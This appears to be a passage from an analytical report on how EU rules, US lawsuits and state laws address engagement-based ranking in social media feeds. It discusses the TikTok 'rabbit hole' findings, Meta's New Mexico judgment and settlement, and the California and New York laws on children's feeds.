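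Article 27 requires a platform to state its main ranking criteria in plain language in its terms and explain why some count for more than others. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. A company could probably comply by writing that it favours posts people are likely to reply to because it values conversation. It would not have to reveal how much weight it gives a reply, so X went well beyond the requirement by publishing its weights. Disclosure helps users know what they are agreeing to, but a company can still optimise for watch time as long as it says so.

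Article 38 applies only to the largest services. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as what they will like. A feed can rank by engagement without profiling, for example by showing everyone the videos that most people watch to the end. TikTok's feed without profiling, which it introduced in 2023, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. TikTok doesn't use predictions about the users who choose this feed, but it still decides for them that popular videos should come first.

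Companies also have a reason to make the non-profiled feed easy to lose. In the 2020 Meta experiment, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because both apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ruled that this broke the Digital Services Act and ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice. Meta said it would appeal. Article 38 does not require companies to publish how many people use the non-profiled option. If it is no more popular than other feed controls, nearly everyone still sees the profiled feed.

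Articles 34 and 35 can reach further because they concern a feed's effects. At least once a year, the largest services must assess how their design, including their recommender systems, may harm, for example, fundamental rights, public debate, children and mental well-being. They must then reduce these risks, if necessary by changing the ranking. But each company writes the first assessment of its own product.

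### How TikTok rated its own risks

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok accepts that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may harm their well-being even if every video complies with its rules. It calls this "Concentrated Content", but rates it only as part of a broad category that includes other risks, such as dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category's overall risk as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them, so readers cannot tell how it rated Concentrated Content on its own.

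TikTok's main remedy, which it calls dispersion, is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok does not disclose how many similar videos it considers too many. As evidence that its measures work, it cites the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola points out, the removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

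In its discussion of adults, TikTok attributes possible harm to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". This again defends the platform by appealing to user choice, in a report that is supposed to examine the platform's own design.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation into TikTok more than two years ago (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok this year.

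In its February findings, the Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations lead to compulsive use. It argued that a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. TikTok already had screen-time limits, but the Commission did not think they were enough. Verfassungsblog (2026) suggested that the findings might be a "game-changer" because the Commission had moved beyond illegal content to the design of the platform. TikTok called them "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

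In July the Commission turned to minors, and its findings had little to do with ranking. It found that TikTok let adults view children's accounts, according to ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026). MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists cyberbullying and predatory behaviour among the risks.

The November findings are mostly about ranking. The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the result a "rabbit hole" and describes it as harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok allegedly failed to assess this risk properly and to take effective measures against it.

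*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives more detail from officials. They had obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos with help from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because their concern was repetition. They found that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

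The Commission says the "not interested" button has little effect because TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. TikTok has not published its formula, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed scores each video by the seconds it expects someone to watch, minus 20 times the probability that they will press "not interested".

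| | Expected seconds | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting video | 40 | 0.60 | 28 | −12 |
| Cookery video | 20 | 0.05 | 19 | −1 |

The dieting video ranks first, although the user will probably reject it. The penalty would have to rise from 20 to more than 36 for the cookery video to rank first. If TikTok stopped counting viewing time, the cookery video would rank first at any penalty.

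The Commission wants TikTok to make that change, rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, make controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. Officials called the case the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking, and one told reporters that it addressed "a business model". But the Commission has not told TikTok what to maximise instead. If TikTok dropped viewing time and kept predicted likes and shares, it would still be ranking by engagement.

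### How strong the case is

The Commission needs to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly and did too little about it. It does not need to prove that TikTok's ranking has made Europeans more depressed on average, which would be very hard. Isola's reading of the risk report supports the charge that TikTok assessed the risk badly.

*EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This shows that a rabbit hole can form quickly, but not how many users fall into one or how it affects them.

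TikTok may hold better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal review found the company had kept about 10% of users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show whether the changes reduced repetition and perhaps harm, though one death is not enough to establish what they would have prevented.

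TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. As of 16 November, TikTok still had to respond formally, according to Dittmer, and the Commission has made no final decision on any of the three sets of findings.

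If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does not publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. Six percent of that would be about $11 billion. Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come next year and that the Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

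### A switch for autoplay

The proposed Digital Fairness Act treats addictive design as a consumer protection issue. The European Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023, according to its publication *Digital Fairness Act*. The proposal would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices, and much of it would apply to smaller companies as well as the largest platforms.

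Consumer law protects people when they make a "transactional decision", such as buying something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service also counts. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into spending another hour on its feed, even if they spent no money.

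The proposal treats some practices much more strictly than others:

| Treatment | Practices |
|---|---|
| Banned for everyone | Ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision |
| Banned for minors | Loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what is inside |
| Off by default for minors | Virtual currencies that cost real money, until a parent approves them |
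| Allowed with an off switch for adults | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app day after day, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and AI that simulates a relationship to keep people engaged |

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the ban on loot boxes, and *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports the rule on currencies. Article 17 covers addictive features, and *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) sums up its main requirement as an off switch. Some details of what adults could turn off come from a Chinese news article about a draft, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026).

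In early 2025 the Commission considered going further, with options that included turning addictive features off by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. It later rejected turning these features off by default for everyone, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

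An autoplay switch can help people even though it does not change the ranking. A pause between videos might make it easier to stop watching, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes sessions shorter and more valuable to the user. But the same formula would still choose the videos, and a company that wanted to recover the lost viewing time could look for videos that were harder to stop watching. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a law that lists features will always lag behind new ones. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the Commission update the rules on addictive features without a new law.

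The Commission estimates that its measures would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time they would otherwise lose, and cost businesses €678 million a year. The estimate covers the whole proposal, from subscriptions to influencers, so it can't show that the switches are worth having. It also depends on what an hour is worth and which hours count as lost, and economists can't settle either question from usage figures alone.

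The Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply twelve months after it entered into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches that affect much of the EU.

### A limit on engagement in children's feeds

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would deal with ranking more directly. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation inspired this rule. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

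Much depends on the word "solely". Suppose that a platform scores videos like this:

score = 0.99 × predicted engagement + 0.01 × predicted survey answer

If a platform gave other signals a small weight, its ranking would no longer rely solely on engagement, but children would see almost the same feed as before. Most large platforms already subtract points for things such as clickbait, so they could argue that they comply today. To change what children see, the law or its enforcers would have to specify how much the other signals must count, or test the resulting feeds.

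### Who has to do the work

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the Digital Fairness Act leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. She compares the proposed switches to cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, and people's frustration with the banners became an argument against privacy law. She also worries that a company accused of manipulation could use the switch as a defence.

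She is probably right that few people would go looking for a switch, but whether they use one depends a lot on how companies offer it. Most people set a time limit when Allcott and colleagues guided them through it. A regulator could, for example, require a prompt during a long session instead of a line in a settings menu. The proposal also forbids companies from designing interfaces that undermine its rules, which should prevent the worst obstacles.

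Turning the features off by default, like Quiggin's opt-in rule for ranked feeds, would still give better evidence of what people want, and people who like autoplay could turn it back on with one tap. The Commission's worry about business models suggests that it expects many people to leave the features off, since the default would disrupt those models only if they did.

Public support for the stricter option is harder to judge. In the Commission's consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action*. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. But people who answer a consultation choose to take part, and the 58% excludes everyone who opposed EU action. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers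 from online scams* (2026) quotes critics who already say the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

### Vague duties and precise rules

Dittmer thinks the Digital Services Act's great achievement is its focus on risks, but sees slow enforcement as its great weakness. Companies assess themselves without a clear standard, and regulators then have to prove that the companies fell short. More than two years after opening its case against TikTok, the Commission has not issued a final decision on the platform's ranking. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

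Precise rules would be quicker to enforce, but companies can more easily satisfy them without changing much, as the word "solely" shows. A company could respond to a ban on counting viewing time by predicting replays or return visits instead. A broad duty to reduce harm applies to whatever a company tries next. The two approaches work best together, with a few precise rules for practices that regulators understand well and a general duty for the rest.

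Vague rules also give regulators power. *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?* predates the proposal and includes the complaint that the Commission prefers loose definitions because they let it put pressure on companies case by case. The proposal partly addresses this by naming features and listing banned designs. The complaint still holds for the Digital Services Act, under which TikTok could not know in advance how many similar videos were too many.

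### Whether regulators impose values of their own

The Commission wants TikTok to show people less of some lawful content that they have been watching, though officials stressed that the case is not about removing content. The Commission has decided that mental health matters more than giving people whatever holds their attention, a value judgement that would apply even to users who disagree with it.

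The remedy limits how far values are imposed on users, because the Commission mainly wants TikTok to give more weight to what users ask for, not to choose their topics for them. Milli and colleagues found that people wanted the political posts selected by Twitter's ranking less than those in a chronological feed, which is some evidence for favouring requests over viewing time. But following requests can conflict with the Commission's other aim of preventing rabbit holes. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for dieting videos. If TikTok follows the request, it may deepen the rabbit hole, and if it spaces out the videos, it overrules the user. The Commission will have to decide which aim comes first, at least for children and vulnerable adults.

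Lazar asks who may use such power, and the Commission has a much better claim to it than TikTok, because the elected European Parliament and the national governments passed the Digital Services Act and TikTok can challenge a decision in court. The Commission does less well on publicity. Officials said their testing methods had to stay secret so that platforms could not game them. That is sensible, but it means users can't yet check the evidence for changing their feeds. A final decision with detailed reasons would partly correct this.

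European law has less claim to govern users elsewhere, who had no vote on it. TikTok could avoid imposing it on them by changing its feed only in Europe. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, told Stokel-Walker that different laws make it almost inevitable that platforms will have quite different versions, and that TikTok's American version has already begun to diverge after its sale to new investors. Isola was less sure that Europe would get a separate feed, because American states were also suing TikTok over its design.

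## What American courts and state laws have done about feeds

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so the main pressure on feeds comes from lawsuits and state laws. Families, school districts and state attorneys general are suing platforms over designs they say harm young people. California and New York have also passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for anyone under 18. Meta now faces very large payments, and a judge has let California enforce its law, but none of these rulings specifies what a company's feed should optimise for.

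### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher of what other people post. A person libeled on Facebook can sue whoever wrote the post, but usually not Facebook. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have long applied it to editors' decisions about what to print and where to put it.

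A feed consists of other people's posts in an order the company has chosen, so a platform can defend itself by arguing both that the posts are their authors' expression and that the order is its own. The second argument can undermine the first. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

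Most plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications rather than over posts. A notification at two in the morning, for example, can wake a child whatever it is about. The argument is weaker for ranking, because ranking means choosing which posts to show. The ranking formula depends on the company's values more than any other part of the product does, and it is also the hardest part to challenge in court.

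On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected an appeal by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which had claimed immunity under Section 230. Thousands of lawsuits can now go ahead, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*.

### The verdict in Los Angeles

The trial at which Zuckerberg and Goodrow defended their products was an early test of these claims. A young woman said that Meta and YouTube had harmed her health by designing their services to be addictive, and in March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

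The case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides judge how juries will treat the many similar claims still pending. The jurors had to decide whether the companies had harmed one person, not whether they harm the average user. Social media could seriously harm a few people even if its average effects are small, as the deactivation experiments suggest they are for adults. The verdict is therefore not evidence that everyone needs a different feed. A jury in such a case decides who pays and leaves any changes to the product to the company.

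### New Mexico's order against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The case began with a jury trial on whether Meta had misled teenagers about the risks of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026), the jurors estimated that 75,000 people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform but would have stayed away if properly informed of the risks. They applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

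This is close to asking whether the teenagers' use amounted to consent, and the jury decided that for 75,000 of them it did not. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, so the jury's figure equals nearly two in five of them. The jury's figure can only be a rough estimate, because nobody knows how each teenager would have reacted to a warning.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the health or safety of a whole community. According to Education Week (2026), he said the psychological harm to children could be seen as the company's pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards addressing the harm. PPC Land reports that $420 million of this will pay for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment.

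In its order, the court comes close to saying that Meta had the wrong objective. It quotes an internal presentation from June 2023: "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". It also relies on testimony from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms. He said Meta could optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over the long run instead of in short experiments.

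The evidence of harm is more open to dispute. An expert for the state estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media, a much bigger effect than the experiments on adults would suggest. The expert based the estimate on a review of medical literature and a single year's survey of young people, adjusting for other known differences between them. The estimate also covers all social media, and the order notes that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram. Biedscheid held Meta responsible only for its own contribution.

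He also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Education Week reports that these rules apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta has said it will appeal.

### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Torrez had also asked the court to make Meta change its recommendations and autoplay. Biedscheid refused, granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". According to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, he thought such an order would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed", which raised problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

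Yet the judge had also held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from paying, because the state's complaint concerned Meta's design, not users' posts. The blogger rawveg (2026) points out in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* that the court blamed the design for the harm and then declined to change it. The findings list recommendation algorithms, autoplay and infinite scroll among the features that encourage excessive use. It is odd to treat ranking as design when deciding whether Meta must pay, but as the display of content when deciding what it must change.

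However, a court order interferes more directly than a bill. A judge who rewrote a ranking formula would be deciding which posts children see, and would have to keep supervising the formula as Meta updated it. Biedscheid also thought he had to deal with the nuisance without making Meta's platforms uncompetitive or unworkable.

Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online, according to News From The States.

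### The states' trial ends in a settlement

A much larger trial, in which 29 states were suing Meta, opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. According to a pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the states alleged that Meta had used features it knew were harmful to young users and had hidden this from the public. They also alleged that it had collected personal information from children under 13 without meeting federal rules on notice and consent. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had begun to testify when the parties settled on 26 August (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

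The judge approved the agreement the same day, and Meta did not admit liability, according to ComplexDiscovery. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not New Mexico, Texas or Florida. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC wants further action on how companies use young people's data.

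The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Meta must stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has and must offer them a feed without personalisation. An independent auditor will check that it complies. Meta had announced safety features before, but JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that these are legally binding, so the company can't quietly drop them.

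Critics object that state time limits leave the ranking unchanged. "The states put a meter on the machine," one critic, Rubinowitz, told Techopedia, adding that the machine was exactly what it had been before. The critics are mostly right. A time limit shortens the sessions of a teenager who finds it hard to stop, which is a real benefit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But it doesn't affect what the feed shows during the two hours it allows, and it counts an hour of chatting with friends the same as an hour the teenager regrets.

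The feed without personalisation could matter more, but teenagers will have to choose it, and few users of any age change such settings. Vihaan, a teenager who joined Instagram at 12, says its algorithm sent him frightening posts about his acne. He told Stocktonia that Meta should make the unpersonalised feed the default.

The settlement also accounts for the risk that a company which restricts itself may lose users to its rivals. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour, and the night-time block will run from 10pm to 7am. Daily Journal reports that Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to follow. That would suit Meta, but it would also suit many teenagers, who give up less under a limit that also applies to their friends. The students who wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid for everyone to leave, had the same problem.

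### Feeds that need a parent's consent

California's law on feeds, SB 976, imposes requirements that the settlement does not. Platforms may not give a minor a personalised feed based on past behaviour unless a parent consents. They must also limit a minor's feed to an hour a day by default, and by 2027 they must assess whether each user is a minor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*.

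New York's SAFE for Kids Act, adopted in June 2024, takes the same approach. A platform needs a parent's consent before it can use information about a minor to select or rank posts in the minor's feed, though it can still show posts from accounts the minor follows. It also needs consent to send notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6am. The law has no equivalent of California's one-hour default. The legislature left details, such as how platforms should check ages and obtain consent, to the state's attorney general, and set the law to take effect 180 days after the final rules.

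| | Time limit for under-18s | Personalised feed for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico order | 90 hours a month | Stays |
| Settlement with the states | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it | Stays, but users can choose a feed without personalisation |
| California's SB 976 | One hour a day by default | Off unless a parent consents |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | None | Off unless a parent consents |

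The two state laws resemble the opt-in rule that Quiggin prefers, except that the parent opts in instead of the user. They therefore mainly address the complaint that companies impose an objective on users. Parents have a better claim than Meta to decide what a 13-year-old sees, although a 17-year-old may reasonably object to either of them deciding. The laws do much less to address the complaint that the objective is the wrong one. As in Europe, a platform could still rank by general popularity, which does not depend on the individual's behaviour. Once a parent has consented, the platform can rank by engagement as before.

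### Whether a ranked feed is speech

Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block SB 976. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that the law stops it from showing teenagers the kind of "edited compilation" of other people's expression that the Supreme Court had protected the year before in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Court said in that case that a platform expresses itself when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to allow and promote.

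On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. He agreed that moderation can be expressive, because a company that bars posts encouraging self-harm makes a moral judgement. But he described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board approves of cats. The ruling is preliminary, so the companies could still win on this point, though Davila found that unlikely.

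His reasoning holds for the predictions but not for the weights, which someone at the company has to choose. The feed is also a poor mirror of its users, since X's ranking slightly favoured posts that conflicted with their own values.

The result may still be right, because a decision can involve values without expressing a message. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till has put sales ahead of its customers' health, but few people would call the display a message. Similarly, a user who sees a quarrel at the top of a feed is unlikely to conclude that Meta thinks quarrels are good.

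Meta's defences are also in tension. In Los Angeles, Zuckerberg treated time spent as a sign that users value the product, which suggests that the feed mainly follows their choices. In the California case, Meta says that the feed is its own edited work. Both can be true, since newspaper editors also print what they think readers want, but the more Meta stresses its editorial role, the harder it is to attribute the feed's choices to users.

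In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether feeds that respond solely to how users behave online are protected. The word "solely" matters here, as it does in the proposed European rule for children's feeds, because most large platforms also mark posts down for things like clickbait. A company could strengthen its claim to protection by adding more standards of this kind. American law may therefore give the least protection to a feed that ranks purely by engagement, and the most to one that follows a considered view of what is worth reading. A state can probably limit personalisation, but it would have much more trouble requiring a platform to promote bridging posts or reliable news.

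### Whether design liability punishes editors

Opponents can argue that the lawsuits get round the First Amendment. A newspaper that puts murders on its front page to sell more copies is exercising editorial judgement, and a reader who becomes anxious can't sue over the layout. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a damages award can violate the First Amendment just as a criminal law can. Opponents can ask why Biedscheid could make Meta pay for the results of its ranking if he couldn't order Meta to change it.

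Large payments could also make platforms too cautious. A platform's safest response to a claim about eating disorders is to stop recommending anything on the subject to teenagers, including posts by people who have recovered. In its order, the New Mexico court accepted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find one another, especially those who lack a safe community offline.

Plaintiffs can reply that most of what they complain about isn't editing. Autoplay and late-night notifications work the same way whatever the post contains. A newspaper also prints the same front page for everybody, while a feed is rearranged for each user according to how long they looked at earlier posts. A company that tells parents its product is safe while its own research suggests otherwise faces liability for what it said, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial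 claims.

This reply is convincing for deception and for features such as notifications. It works for the ranking formula only if higher courts accept Davila's view that predicting what someone will watch is not expression. If they don't, plaintiffs could still win cases about almost everything around the ranking, but not about the ranking.

### Whether damages change the objective

Biedscheid's comparison with pollution suggests how a payment could do more than compensate people. Economists favour taxes on pollution because a factory can lower its tax by polluting less. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a platform earns $2 billion a year more from teenagers when it ranks by engagement than when it ranks by their survey answers.

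| What the platform must pay each year | Gain left if it keeps engagement-based ranking | Gain left if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion, whatever it does | $0.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| $1.7 billion, but only if it keeps engagement-based ranking | $0.3 billion | $0 |
| $2.5 billion, but only if it keeps engagement-based ranking | −$0.5 billion | $0 |

The platform does better by switching only in the last row. A payment gives a company a financial reason to change its objective if the amount depends on the objective and is more than the objective earns.

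The settlement with the states is most like the first row. Nothing in the terms California announced would reduce Meta's payments if it changed its ranking. The $17 billion is also modest for a company that took in $201 billion in 2025. Spread over ten years, it is about three days' revenue a year. Fortune (2026) puts it at roughly 1% of what Meta expects to earn over the decade, and considers the redesign more important than the money. The four states whose claims came to trial had sought about $200 billion, according to the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026).

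The total in New Mexico is much higher. The penalty and the fund come to $942 million, or about $4,800 for each of the state's monthly teenage Instagram users. Torrez has said that the same judgment in all fifty states would cost Meta $150 billion, rawveg reports. That would be three-quarters of Meta's annual revenue, too much for any company to treat as a routine expense. Investors don't seem to expect that outcome. Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling, according to Education Week (2026).

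Future lawsuits are closer to the lower rows of the table, because a company that keeps a harmful design risks having to pay for it again. That risk could change decisions like the one Facebook made in 2020. A fix for posts that users called bad for the world was leading people to open the app less often, so Facebook weakened it. If the company had expected to pay enough in lawsuits, keeping the stronger fix might have cost it less.

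But a company will tend to change whatever is easiest to sue over. It can add warnings, check ages and silence notifications at night, and so remove much of its legal risk while the feed goes on maximising engagement. It can also do less research on the harms it causes. The New Mexico order relies heavily on Meta's internal research, including a 2022 presentation which reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Meta would have been harder to sue if it had never done that research. The auditor in the states' settlement has wide access to Meta's information and can report concerns to the attorneys general, which should make it harder for Meta to avoid awkward findings. However, the auditor's job is to check that Meta keeps to the agreement, which does not require Meta to change what its personalised feed optimises for.
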